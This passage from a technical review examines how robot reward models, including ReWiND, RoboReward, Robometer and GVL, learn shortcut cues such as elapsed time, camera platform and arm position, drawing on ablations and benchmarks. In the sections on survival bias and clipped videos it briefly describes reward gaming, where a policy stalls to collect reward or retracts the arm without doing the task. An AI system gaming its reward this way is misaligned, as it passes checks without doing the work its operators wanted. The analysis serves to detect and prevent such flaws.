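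Frame positions could still reveal elapsed time. ReWiND uses a transformer, a type of network that needs position codes or some other source of order to tell pulling from pushing. Zhang and colleagues reduce every video to 16 evenly spaced frames, so in a complete demonstration, frame $j$ has the label $j/16$ whatever it shows. An unfinished attempt reduced in the same way also ends at position 16. They put a position code only on the first frame to keep the model from using these positions to "cheat". This may not hide position completely. The network processes each frame using all earlier frames but no later ones, so it could in principle compute how many came before.

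They tested these choices on 17 simulated tasks that the reward model had not trained on. One measure is the rank correlation between predicted progress and time in successful demonstrations. Another is how well the reward ranks failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. Each task has two attempts of each type, made by policies at different stages of training. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

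| Version of ReWiND | Correlation with time | Ranking of policy attempts | Average reward gap between quality levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| No rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Position codes on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| No machine-written instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| No Open X-Embodiment data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| No data from the test environment | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

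With the position codes, the score followed time more closely in demonstrations but ranked policy attempts less well. One would expect this if the model inferred progress from the codes. Testing only on successful demonstrations would have favoured the worse reward. The difference in ranking is fairly small, though. If Zhang and colleagues averaged the ranking score over tasks, the difference is equivalent to putting one neighbouring pair in the wrong order in about four of the 17 tasks.

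Rewinding had a larger effect on ranking, but the reason is less clear. Removing the machine-written paraphrases of the instructions hurt ranking almost as much as removing rewinding, even though the paraphrases have nothing to do with time. Rewinding may have helped by discouraging reliance on frame counts, by showing the model something like failure, or simply by adding variety to a small data set. These tests used demonstrations of only 20 tasks, with five episodes each.

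ReWiND is also subject to survival bias, because its policy receives the predicted progress as reward at every step. Zhang and colleagues end an episode at success and add a bonus of 200 in simulation or 125 on the real robot. A simulated episode lasts at most 128 steps, with a reward of at most about 1 per step, so stalling can't give more reward than the bonus. Real episodes can last 250 steps, and an agent that stalled at a predicted progress of 0.9 could collect 225, more than the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, which they used for pre-training in simulation, that total falls to about 83, less than the bonus for finishing immediately. Ending episodes at success and adding a bonus requires a reliable success signal, which a person provided on the real robot.

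### Rewound videos and real failures

A rewound video shows the arm retracing its movement, but after a real drop the cup may roll away while the arm carries on. Zhang and colleagues accept that rewinding can produce physically implausible sequences, but argue that these won't occur when the policy acts, so the model's scores for them should not affect training.

This reply is only partly convincing. A policy won't receive rewards for sequences it never produces, but the main objection is that the failures it does produce are missing from the training data. Training on impossible videos can also affect the network's scores for real ones, since both use the same parameters. For instance, every image in the rewound part exactly copies an earlier one, so the model could learn to find the copy and repeat its label. That rule won't work when a dropped cup lands somewhere new.

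The ranking test is a better response to the objection, because its failures came from policies acting in the simulator and not from reversed videos. Rewinding raised the ranking score from 0.56 to 0.82 on those attempts. However, few of the 17 tasks involve lifting an object, so the test provides little evidence about drops.

Rewinding also leaves out failures in which nothing is undone. In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues separate drops and spills from attempts that stall or oscillate, and from smooth attempts at the wrong task. In their examples, predicted progress falls sharply after a drop, levels off or oscillates during a stall, and stays low when the robot does the wrong task. Of these failures, a rewound video resembles only the drop. Robometer was trained on natural failures as well as rewound videos, so its examples don't show that rewinding alone would be enough.

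*Grana* (2026), which describes a reward model for long robot tasks, gives an example of a real mistake that fits neither elapsed-time labels nor rewinding. The robot lost a screw it was supposed to insert. It then picked up a drill, took it to the empty hole, put it back and returned to the screw. The *Grana* label keeps progress on the insertion at zero for about 19 seconds of this, although the robot was moving. Elapsed-time labels would have risen from 22% to 73% over the same period, because the whole subtask lasted 37 seconds. Rewinding would have made the labels fall steadily, as if the robot were undoing its earlier work step by step.

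### Shuffling the frames

A model can rely on time even if nobody has trained it on robot rewards. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general vision-language model, a task description and 30 frames of a video, and asked how complete the task was in each frame. When the frames were in order, the answers tended to rise steadily whatever the quality of the attempt. The team suggests that earlier training on ordered videos may be the cause. Choosing better negatives for reward training can't prevent a shortcut that the model already has.

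Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames before asking the model for the percentages, so the model has to judge progress from what each frame shows. GVL still labels the video's first frame, because many actions look plausible in reverse. Shuffled frames of a drawer opening, for example, could also come from a video of a drawer closing.

To test GVL, Ma and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. They expected a lower correlation for failures than for good demonstrations, since failed attempts often contain repeated or aimless movements. They collected 1,000 attempts at each of six simulated two-armed tasks, using policies that succeeded about half the time. When they classified attempts with a correlation above 0.5 as successful, they were right 71% of the time, or 75% when the prompt included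 one example episode. Asking a vision-language model directly whether the task had succeeded gave the right answer 62% of the time.

Without shuffling, the correlations had largely the same distribution for successes and failures. This is good evidence that frame order was a shortcut, because the comparison changed only the order. But the correlation measures whether the frames have a recognisable order, not whether the robot succeeded, so a robot that smoothly lifted the wrong block might also score well. Ma and colleagues note that repetitive tasks such as wiping and stirring are unsuitable too, since their frames have no unique order.

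The survey by Liang and colleagues similarly criticises order tests on demonstrations, because any score that rises with time can pass them. It also reports that frame-by-frame scores tend to follow chronology. *RARM* (2026), which introduces a progress reward for robot manipulation, gives an example. On a failed cloth-folding attempt, GVL's accumulated reward was 97% of its total for a successful one, compared with 50% for RARM's own model. The comparison covers only one task, and the accumulated totals could not fall, so a model got no credit for recognising a setback.

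### Irregular timing and labels for setbacks

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, trained a reward model on over 7,000 hours of video and took several measures to keep it from relying on elapsed time. The training label is the number of seconds left until the task is complete. A second output predicts the time between neighbouring input frames, which is negative when the second frame comes from earlier in the video. Many recordings continue after the task is done, so the team also trimmed some of them to avoid counting the extra movement as progress.

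Each training example contains eight frames taken at irregular intervals. In half of the examples the frames are in random order, and in the rest they move mostly forwards with occasional steps back. The team also restricts attention, the mechanism that lets one part of the input influence another, so that during training a prediction for one frame can't use the internal values behind the predictions for other frames. Otherwise, the model could continue a smooth curve from its other predictions without using the new image.

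Huang and colleagues tested the model on 976 quality-labelled attempts from six unfamiliar data sets. They used Kendall's $\tau_a$, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. The full model scored 0.704. It scored 0.611 without the attention restriction, 0.207 with evenly spaced frames, and 0.159 without shuffling. Ignoring ties, the full model ranked about 85% of pairs correctly, and the version without shuffling about 58%.

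The large effect of even spacing is surprising because that version still shuffled the frames. Huang and colleagues say regular intervals let the model reproduce a typical pattern of values. This could happen because evenly spaced frames from a demonstration always end near completion. The model could then put the eight images in order and give the last one almost no time remaining, even if the attempt had stopped halfway.

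These results also suggest that the guards matter more than the change of label. A version of Robometer trained only on progress scored 0.292 on the same test, better than RynnValue without shuffling or with even spacing. ReWiND scored 0.014, despite training on rewound videos. This low score was somewhat predictable from ReWiND's own ablation, in which its ranking score fell to 0.18 without data from the test environment.

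The attention restriction is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues used it only in training and found that the model ranked attempts better with ordinary one-way attention at test time. So the restriction may help the model learn useful features without being needed for scoring.

RynnValue's labels still treat every second of a recording as progress. In the screw example from *Grana*, the time remaining would have fallen from 29 seconds to 10 while the robot moved the drill around. Shuffling the frames can't correct this, because the error is in the label. The team substitutes a mismatched instruction in 10% of examples. For these, it turns off training on the time remaining but still trains the output for time between frames, so the label for that output doesn't depend on the instruction. A separate text output is trained to indicate the mismatch.

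*World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses stalls more directly. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues start from $t/T$ labels but keep, repeat or reverse stretches of frames. Repeating a stretch teaches the model that time can pass without progress, which rewinding alone does not. Wang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on standard tests of frame order and on 800 imperfect attempts whose frames people had labelled. Their model also builds on a world model, a network that learns to predict how scenes change, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels.

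*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) instead predicts the change between two images and adds up these changes to estimate progress. Its estimates stayed consistent when the same video was sampled at different rates, as expected if the model doesn't judge progress by the number of frames. In another demonstration, a person moved the target slot while the robot was trying to insert an object. The estimated progress fell sharply when the robot missed, and the robot then realigned the object and completed the insertion. A score based only on elapsed time would have kept rising, but this demonstration shows only one attempt.

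## Training-data ablations in large robot reward models

Large reward models learn from videos pooled from many laboratories, so a video's source can become a cue, which cannot happen with data from a single robot. Each laboratory has its own arm, table and camera angle, so almost any frame shows the source. If most failures come from one source and most successes from others, a model can predict many labels by recognising the source.

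RoboReward and Robometer both fine-tune Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, on robot videos. Most of the evidence about their negatives comes from ablations, which involve retraining the model without part of its training data and comparing the errors.

### How RoboReward makes failures out of successes

Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each Open X-Embodiment data set they chose. All of these succeeded, so each got the top score of 5. The team added RoboArena, a collection of attempts by robot policies that human evaluators had scored from 0 to 100, and converted those scores to the same five-point scale. RoboArena supplies 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples. It contains real failures, but all on one platform, a Franka arm in the standard DROID set-up.

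The scores depend on the state at the end of the video:

- 5: the final state meets every requirement.
- 4: the right object is in the right place, but one minor requirement is missing.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are missing.
- 2: there is a small change towards the goal.
- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed.

To get lower scores from demonstrations, the team keeps the video and changes the command, which they call counterfactual relabelling:

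1. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. GPT-5 mini plans four new commands, for which the same video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 and 4.
3. A small language model, Qwen3 4B, writes the commands one at a time.
4. GPT-5 mini checks that the commands make sense for the video and that the scores fit the rubric. If they don't, the system tries again.

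For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot, the instruction "place pepper in the shelf" counts as partial progress, because the robot did move the pepper. "Clean the pot on the stove" counts as no success.

These are harder mismatched-instruction negatives than random swapping produces. The prompts require the new command to name only visible objects and not to describe something already true at the start. A model therefore can't reject the pair just because the named object is missing, as it often could in the gridworld experiments.

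The wording of some commands might still reveal that they were generated. Qwen3 also corrects the spelling and grammar of the original commands, so typos no longer show which commands people wrote. But a command that deserves a 4 must differ from the original in one small requirement, which may make it longer or more specific than the commands people write. Testing a model on the commands without the videos would measure how much the wording reveals.

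The team makes the other synthetic negatives by cutting each successful video at an early, middle or late point and keeping the original command. GPT-5 mini then checks the assigned score, which is useful because a late cut may fall after the robot has already finished.

The prompt for checking examples is ambiguous about wrong objects. Its rubric gives a 1 when the robot handled the wrong object, but its notes on borderline cases list wrong object identity as an example of a 3. Under another rule, GPT-5 mini must reject the example if the command's main object doesn't match the one in the video. This rule is probably meant to catch misnamed objects, but it may also have removed examples that would have taught the model to penalise wrong-object failures. Lee and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The Robometer team, Liang and colleagues, later saw RoboReward give top scores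 during robot training for picking up the wrong object, but that alone doesn't show that the filter was responsible.

### What happened when the synthetic negatives were left out

Lee and colleagues ran their ablation on the 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. The first row is for Qwen3-VL before any training on robot rewards.

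| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped videos or changed commands | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The overall figure is an equally weighted average over 23 subsets, of which 22 come from demonstrations and one is RoboArena. The synthetic negatives therefore made a large difference on videos derived from demonstrations and almost none on the natural failures in RoboArena.

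The improvement from clipping fits the earlier result that swapped instructions alone don't teach a classifier to detect whether a task is complete. But the benchmark contains clipped videos, so a model that never trained on them is at a disadvantage even if clipping doesn't help with real unfinished attempts. The ablation also has no run with clipping but without changed commands, so it can't show what changing the commands adds to clipping.

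Clipping may also introduce a shortcut cue. According to Liang and colleagues, most robot operators for these data sets stop recording only after the arm has partly or fully returned to a neutral position. Clipping a video often removes this movement, so a model could score videos by the arm's position rather than by whether the task was done. An agent might exploit this by retracting the arm without doing the task.

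### Too few kinds of failure, or a cue from the platform?

Lee and colleagues explain the rise to 1.450 by the limited coverage of failures in the training data. RoboArena contains failures from only one platform, so training data without synthetic negatives lacks the variety of failures in the benchmark.

Another interpretation, which they did not test, is that the look of the platform predicted the label. Without synthetic negatives, every score below 5 comes from RoboArena, which uses the DROID platform, so every video from another platform has a score of 5. A model could learn to judge attempts carefully on the DROID set-up and give a 5 to anything that looks different. The DROID set-up alone would not reliably predict a low score, because the training data also include successful demonstrations on it.

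Compared with the original Qwen3-VL, whose error was 1.032, the model trained without synthetic negatives was much worse overall but better on RoboArena, which gives some support to this interpretation. Missing coverage can explain why the model failed to improve on other robots, but less easily why it lost ability it already had. A general tendency to give high scores doesn't fit well either, since it should have hurt performance on RoboArena too.

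The size of the error doesn't show how much the model relied on such a rule, because the error from always answering 5 depends on the average correct score. It would be 2.0 if the five scores were equally common and 1.45 if the correct scores averaged 3.55.

A third possibility is that a model learned to give a 5 to smooth, purposeful movement on any robot, since demonstrations had only that score in training. Outside RoboArena, every video in the benchmark shows a complete or truncated demonstration.

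The benchmark could already help separate these explanations, because it includes 100 examples made from DROID, which uses the same platform as RoboArena but contains demonstrations instead of policy attempts. If the model trained without synthetic negatives did well on these examples and badly on other robots, that would point to the platform. Similar errors on both would point to the style of movement or to a failure to use the instruction. Lee and colleagues report results by subset for the finished models but not for the ablated ones.

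A new training run on RoboArena alone, without successful demonstrations from other robots, could separate coverage from the platform cue more directly. The training data would still contain no failures on those other robots, so if missing coverage causes the model's error on them, the error should stay high. But the data would no longer pair their appearance with a score of 5, so if the platform cue causes the error, it should be closer to that of the original Qwen3-VL. The test should include natural failures on several robots, because demonstrations with changed commands can't separate a platform cue from a preference for skilled movement.

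All these results also depend on a benchmark that came partly from the same pipeline as the training data. Lee and colleagues used different original task descriptions for training and test, and a person checked every test example. However, that person saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning before accepting or rejecting the score. If the model had learned to recognise how Qwen3 phrases a near miss, that shortcut would probably help it on the test too.

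### What each kind of negative leaves out

According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, any distinction that the negatives don't teach has to come from earlier training or other data. Clipping teaches that an unfinished attempt earns partial credit. Changed instructions teach the model to connect the video with the task, but they don't show a robot that follows the right instruction and leaves the object in the wrong place.

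That last distinction is less sharp for RoboReward. If the robot puts the pepper in the pot and the new command is to put it on the shelf, the video shows a pepper in the wrong place, much as it would after a real mistake. But these videos don't show how real mistakes look, because a competent demonstrator always completes something, whereas a failing policy may hesitate, bump into the pot or let the pepper slip.

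Damaging a successful episode produces something closer to a physical failure. AHA does this in simulation, as does FailSafe, a data set of failures with a simulated Franka arm. Other researchers generate videos of failures with a world model. The survey's warning about learning a perturbation's artefacts applies to these failures. Natural failures include subtle quality and safety problems that synthetic ones tend to miss. Few data sets of any kind record whether the evidence needed to judge the attempt was visible to the camera.

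Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. According to the survey, more successful demonstrations can leave the boundary between success and a subtle failure unchanged, and labels from a vision-language model can share that model's shortcuts. In that case, agreement with a related model may only reflect a common bias.

SOAR, one of Robometer's data sources, consists of attempts a robot made on its own, which a vision-language model labelled as successes or failures. Many labels were wrong, so the Robometer team used Qwen3-VL 4B to filter them and removed 45% of the episodes. Robometer is itself a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL 4B, so failures that Qwen3-VL can't recognise could pass the filter with the wrong label and train Robometer to make the same mistake.

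### How Robometer chooses its comparisons

Liang and colleagues designed Robometer to learn from failures without having to score them. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos, and predicts which video shows the instruction carried out better. It also estimates progress in each frame of the first video. The comparison can use a failed attempt without a progress label, as long as the attempt is known to be worse than another.

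Some pairs contain a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Others contain videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them, and the model should predict zero progress for the mismatched video. The remaining pairs contain part of a successful video and a reversed or partly rewound version of it.

To limit shortcuts, the team gave both videos in each pair eight frames, so the model can't use their length to choose between them. In half of the pairs with different tasks, both videos come from the same data set, to discourage the model from relying on the look of a data set. If the videos always came from different data sets, the model could match "put the pot in the sink" to whichever video showed a kitchen. The model can still use this cue in many of the other pairs, and two videos from the same data set can also show different scenes. None of the published ablations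 varies the 50% share.

They also adjusted for recordings that continue after the task is done. For each source, they watched ten episodes, chose a point by which the task was usually complete, typically 80–95% of the way through, and counted later frames as fully complete. If the point is well chosen, some training frames show a finished task before the arm has retreated, which should weaken the cue from the arm's final position. Where the endings varied too much, they used the data only for comparisons.

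About 140,000 of Robometer's million training trajectories come from data sets that mix successes and failures, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated. The survey's warning about the traces that perturbations leave therefore applies to a large share of Robometer's failed trajectories.

### Ablations of Robometer's training data

Robometer removes one type of comparison at a time and tests the resulting models on new recordings from real robots at three universities and on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks. The ranking score is Kendall's $\tau_a$, which is 1 for a perfect order. The gap is the average difference in final reward between successes and failures at the same task.

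| Training comparisons | Ranking, real robots | Gap, real robots | Ranking, LIBERO-90 | Gap, LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.643 | 0.320 | 0.919 | 0.455 |
| No different-task pairs | 0.560 | 0.260 | 0.903 | 0.362 |
| No rewound videos | 0.480 | 0.150 | 0.815 | 0.241 |
| No pairs of better and worse attempts | 0.585 | 0.235 | 0.890 | 0.413 |

Removing rewound videos hurt performance the most on every measure. Somewhat surprisingly, these synthetic negatives mattered more than recorded failures, even on real robots. One reason may be that any successful video can be rewound, while recorded failures cover fewer scenes and robots. But another ablation in the paper also left out failed episodes and scored 0.54 on the real robots, compared with 0.585 in the table. The two set-ups seem nearly the same, so differences of about 0.05 may mean little.

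The small effect of removing different-task pairs doesn't show that they are unimportant, because the ranking test compares attempts at the same task, and a model could do well on it without checking the instruction closely. In a more relevant test, the model has to choose which of two videos matches an instruction. Robometer was right 97.6% of the time, but the team reports this test only for the full model. Running it on the version trained without different-task pairs would show much better what those pairs contribute.

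The LIBERO results have a more serious limitation. The team made failures by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to every action. In a separate experiment, adding 1,929 of these noisy failures to a training set of 1,709 successful simulated episodes raised the ranking score on LIBERO-90 from 0.74 to 0.92. But the failures in LIBERO-90 were made the same way, so a model could have scored well by detecting shaky movement.

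Adding failures also helped on the real robots, where the failures were not noisy replays, but the ranking score rose only from 0.54 to 0.64. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 77% to 82%, compared with 87% to 96% in simulation. The smaller gain is consistent with a model that had partly learned the traces of the noise, but the real test is also harder and used models with different training data. Scoring noisy replays that still succeed would test this directly, since low rewards for them would mean the model was penalising the noise.

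Including failures in the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from them. The team fine-tuned the original Qwen3-VL on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 successful and failed attempts. The resulting model's predicted progress correlated with time at 0.73 on successful videos, but its ranking score was only 0.10, and it gave successes almost the same final reward as failures. Fine-tuning Robometer in the same way gave a ranking score of 0.80.

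Robometer also reports a version of its model trained on RoboReward's data alone, which allows a fairer comparison of the training methods. This version's error on RoboReward's benchmark was 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the RoboReward model of the same size, and it ranked the real-robot attempts slightly better (0.55 against 0.50). So the composition of the data isn't the only thing that matters. But this version added both rewound videos and a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

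### Changed pairs that may be correct

Changing an instruction or an action can accidentally produce a correct example. In CounterAlign, Kondoh and colleagues make each negative by changing only one of the two, and they set an upper limit on similarity that should remove most paraphrases and nearly identical actions.

The label is uncertain when they change both the instruction and the actions. They choose another instruction and take actions from an episode that followed it, at a moment when the robot was in a similar position. Suppose the image shows a bowl and a cup, and the original instruction is to pick up the bowl. The new pair might combine "pick up the cup" with actions that picked up a cup in another episode. If the cup is in about the same place in both episodes, those actions would work here too, and a negative label would be wrong.

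Kondoh and colleagues therefore use positive-unlabelled learning for these pairs, the approach Xu and Denil applied to the agent's own attempts. The loss for the discriminator that judges whether actions suit the instruction is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PN}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nnPU}} - \alpha_H\,\mathcal{H}$$

The first term is ordinary training on positives and negatives, the second is the positive-unlabelled loss, and the last is the reward for uncertainty. $\lambda$ and $\alpha_H$ set the weights.

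As in simulation, the complete method did better than imitation alone on a real two-armed robot, with average success over four household tasks rising from 48% to 63%. Each task had ten trials, with the objects moved from their usual positions. The comparison also includes the benefits of offline reinforcement learning and of the other discriminator, which compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's, so it doesn't measure the effect of the unlabelled pairs alone.

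The simulated ablation isolates that effect better, but the evidence is weak. If each of the four task groups had 100 trials, the gain of about five percentage points on changed tasks is about 1.5 times its standard error. More than half of the gain came from one group, where success rose from 18% to 29%. In tests where the objects had been moved, adding the unlabelled pairs lowered average success from 41% to 38%.

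The ablation compares training with the pairs to training without them, so even a clear improvement would not show that treating them as unlabelled was the right choice. Labelling them negative might have helped just as much. To find out, the team would have to train two discriminators on the same pairs, treating them as negative in one and unlabelled in the other. Checking some of the pairs by hand would also show how many are correct, and so how much harm a negative label could do.

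## Tests of finished reward models on fixed recordings

Few people outside the original team can retrain a large reward model with one source of negatives removed. It is much easier to test the finished model on recorded episodes in which success and a suspected cue disagree, and see which one the score tracks.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a recording shows a robot lifting a red block from a table that also holds a blue one. A tester can keep the video and change the instruction to "lift the blue block". If the score stays the same, the model isn't using the colour word in this scene. Luo and colleagues rescored recorded drawer episodes this way and found that Robometer's scores reflect the type of task but not which drawer the instruction names.

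A tester can also keep the instruction and starting scene the same and change what the robot does. *Video-Language Critic* used such a test to compare versions of its model. In each of 19 cases, the successful video had to score higher than every unsuccessful one that began from the same arrangement of objects. The paper reports that ordinary measures such as test loss were a poor guide to how well a model tracked progress.

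Another test removes an input. If a model separates successes from failures equally well with a blank instruction, it can do so from the video alone. If it still separates them with the video blacked out, it can do so from the wording alone. But blank inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the scores may not reflect normal use. For a cue such as the arm's final position, it is better to compare two successful episodes, one ending with the arm retracted and the other with the arm still over the object. If such pairs differ only in the arm's final position, a consistent gap in their scores comes from that cue.

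### Scoring every video under every instruction

Scoring a set of videos under a set of instructions gives a matrix with a row for each video and a column for each instruction. The correct pairs lie on the diagonal and should have the highest scores. If each row has roughly the same score in every column, the model is ignoring the instruction. If each column is constant, it is ignoring the video. If high scores form a block, for example when every drawer video scores well with every drawer instruction, the model recognises the kind of task but not the particular drawer.

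A two-by-two part of the matrix shows which cues this test can rule out. For videos $v_1, v_2$ with correct instructions $l_1, l_2$ and a score $S$, calculate

$$\Delta = S(v_1,l_1)+S(v_2,l_2)-S(v_1,l_2)-S(v_2,l_1)$$

If the score is the sum of a term that depends only on the video and a term that depends only on the text, $\Delta$ is zero. The effects of lighting, episode length and odd wording therefore cancel, as long as they simply add. The presence of the named object doesn't cancel, because it depends on both the video and the instruction. So if the tasks involve different objects, a clear diagonal is weak evidence of understanding.

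Zhang and colleagues scored videos of 17 unfamiliar simulated tasks under all 17 instructions, and ReWiND's matrix had a clearer diagonal than that of any earlier reward model they tested. But only five pairs of tasks, such as locking and closing a door, name the same object, and these pairs account for 10 of the 272 mismatched cells. A model could reject many of the others by checking which object is in view, which limits what the matrix can show about ReWiND.

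Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, measured the diagonal for 20 real-robot tasks. Their method, also called TOPReward, needs no reward training. It scores a video by asking a general vision-language model whether the video completes the instruction and taking the log-probability of the answer "True". They rescaled each matrix until every row and column summed to 1, so a model that ignored the instruction would average 0.05 on the diagonal. TOPReward averaged 0.42 and Robometer 0.149. If all mismatched cells were equal, a correct pair would have about 14 times the weight of a mismatched one for TOPReward and 3.3 times for Robometer.

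Robometer can have a faint diagonal and still be 97.6% accurate at choosing which of two videos matches an instruction, because it only has to score the matching video higher, by any margin. The comparison with TOPReward also depends on how the team converted two different kinds of score into weights.

An earlier version of Chen and colleagues' score used the probability of the instruction's words given the video, and it worked less well. They suspect that it relied on the object-presence cue, rewarding any named object in view, so that an apple on the table would raise the score for peeling the apple.

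### RRM-Bench-1K: recordings where success and its usual signs disagree

The survey by Liang and colleagues includes a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, with 1,117 videos of robot policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. The failures all happened naturally. Annotators marked events such as completions, drops and reversals, and a program turned these marks into a score for the state of the task at each moment. This score falls when the robot undoes something it had achieved. Four contrast suites each target a different cue:

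- *Action–Effect* contains movements that look right but have no effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that does not flip.
- *Semantic/Ordered Constraint* contains competent handling of the wrong object, placements at the wrong destination, and steps done in the wrong order.
- *Persistence/Reversal* contains achievements that the robot later undoes, for example by knocking over a shelf after putting a book on it.
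- *Visibility* contains episodes in which the camera misses the evidence needed to judge the outcome.

The team tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were specialised reward evaluators, seven were general vision-language models, and one was a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. The general models received either two neighbouring frames at a time or the whole sequence.

Final scores were often good at ranking whole episodes. In the 28 tasks whose episodes differed in completion, the episode with the highest final score was also the most complete 85% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised one, against 44% for a random choice. Of the tenth of episodes that Robometer scored highest, all were full successes. The share was 93% for RoboReward's top tenth and would be 47% for a random tenth.

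The first two suites are harder. Liang and colleagues counted how many of their 34 failed episodes received *false credit*, meaning a final score at least as high as that of the median full success at the same task. About half of the successes reach that median by definition, so an uninformative score would give false credit to about half of the failures. The last three columns of the table measure how well each model detected falls in the task state from one second to the next. F1 combines the share of predicted falls that were real with the share of real falls that the model predicted, and 1 is perfect.

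| Model | Correlation with elapsed time, successful episodes | False credit | F1 for falls, Action–Effect | F1 for falls, Constraint | F1 for falls, Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 3% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 0.90 | 6% | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 9% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 50% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| TOPReward | 0.38 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

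VLAC-Cut, which was trained on robot videos with annotated failures and recoveries, was the best specialised model at detecting falls across the whole benchmark, but its final scores were no better than chance at rejecting these failures. With only 34 episodes, small differences in false credit mean little, but the gap between 9% and 50% is hard to attribute to noise.

All the F1 values are low. Falls make up 9.8% of the 17,381 changes in the benchmark, so labelling every change a fall would give an F1 of 0.18. Five of the 18 specialised evaluators tested with a single camera view scored lower.

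Some of this is due to the labels. About half of the falls (863 of 1,702) come at the end of a failed attempt, because the program gives temporary credit during an attempt and then withdraws it. A model that never gave credit for the attempt would count as having missed the fall.

The results for particular causes are therefore more informative. The general models predicted a fall after a drop or a failed release 10 to 36 percentage points more often than they predicted falls overall. After a placement at the wrong destination, the difference was at most 4 points. Specialised models did somewhat better on these 54 wrong placements, though none detected more than half of them. For Robometer, the difference was 19 points. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

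Models detected lost achievements more often. Robometer detected 55% of these falls, 40 percentage points above its overall rate of predicting falls, but VLAC-Cut detected only 15% and RoboReward none. The 66 falls came from just seven episodes, so one unusual episode could change these figures considerably. RoboReward may have detected none simply because it has only five possible scores; its output did not change on 73% of the benchmark's transitions.

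A movement that had no effect caused only 15 of the benchmark's falls, so the benchmark provides little evidence about this kind of fall. In one example, the robot makes a watering motion without watering the plant, and six of the nine models shown keep or raise their scores afterwards.

### Final scores and scores during the episode

Liang and colleagues conclude that the strongest final scores rank whole episodes well enough to select or filter them, while scores during an episode follow its progression more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward, for example, filtered episodes very well but had the lowest F1 for falls among the specialised evaluators. Correlation with elapsed time on successful episodes can't reveal this weakness, because a control that uses only elapsed time gets a perfect 1 without ever predicting a fall.

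To test the second half of the conclusion, the team took 131 episodes that had setbacks or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more with elapsed time than with the state of the task in most of these episodes. This was true in 75% of the episodes for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, so this test alone doesn't show that the models base their scores on the number of frames.

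Another test kept the video fixed and changed the instruction. Liang and colleagues found 322 cases in which the robot had finished a narrower task, such as placing one object, but not the full task. A model that used the instruction should give the video a higher score when the instruction describes the narrower task. The general models that received whole sequences did so in 68–90% of cases. Among the specialised models, VLAC-Cut did so in 39% and four versions of Robo-Dopamine in 29–38%. This is strong evidence that the specialised models were not using the part of the instruction that changed.

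The Visibility suite includes a natural version of the blank-video test, with 22 recordings from cameras that showed no evidence about the task. Six of the seven general models reported progress on 55–99% of the changes when comparing neighbouring frames from these recordings. The prompt required a choice between progress and regress, with no option for uncertainty. The same models reported progress on at most 7% of the changes when they were given whole sequences and could repeat a score.

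### What human evaluators rejected and reward models accepted

A robot can also reach the goal in a way that people would reject. Tian and colleagues compared the rewards from ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL (using GPT-5) with the human scores in RoboArena. They counted a model as right about a pair of attempts at the same task if it gave the higher total reward to the attempt that the evaluator had scored higher.

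The models agreed with the evaluators on 72–77% of pairs for picking and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%.

In one video, recorded on the team's own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, yet the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. These models had apparently learned to recognise progress but not to penalise damage or mess along the way.

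The accuracy figures may partly reflect episode length, because Tian and colleagues summed the rewards from every step. As with survival bias, a long, stalled attempt can then have a higher total than a quick success. If the recordings differed much in length, a model could score every moment sensibly and still rank the attempts wrongly. The bowl and nuts examples don't have this problem, since they show the reward rising within a single video.

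The team then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference. Adding images from real failure videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are usually obvious, but did not help with tool use. Adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

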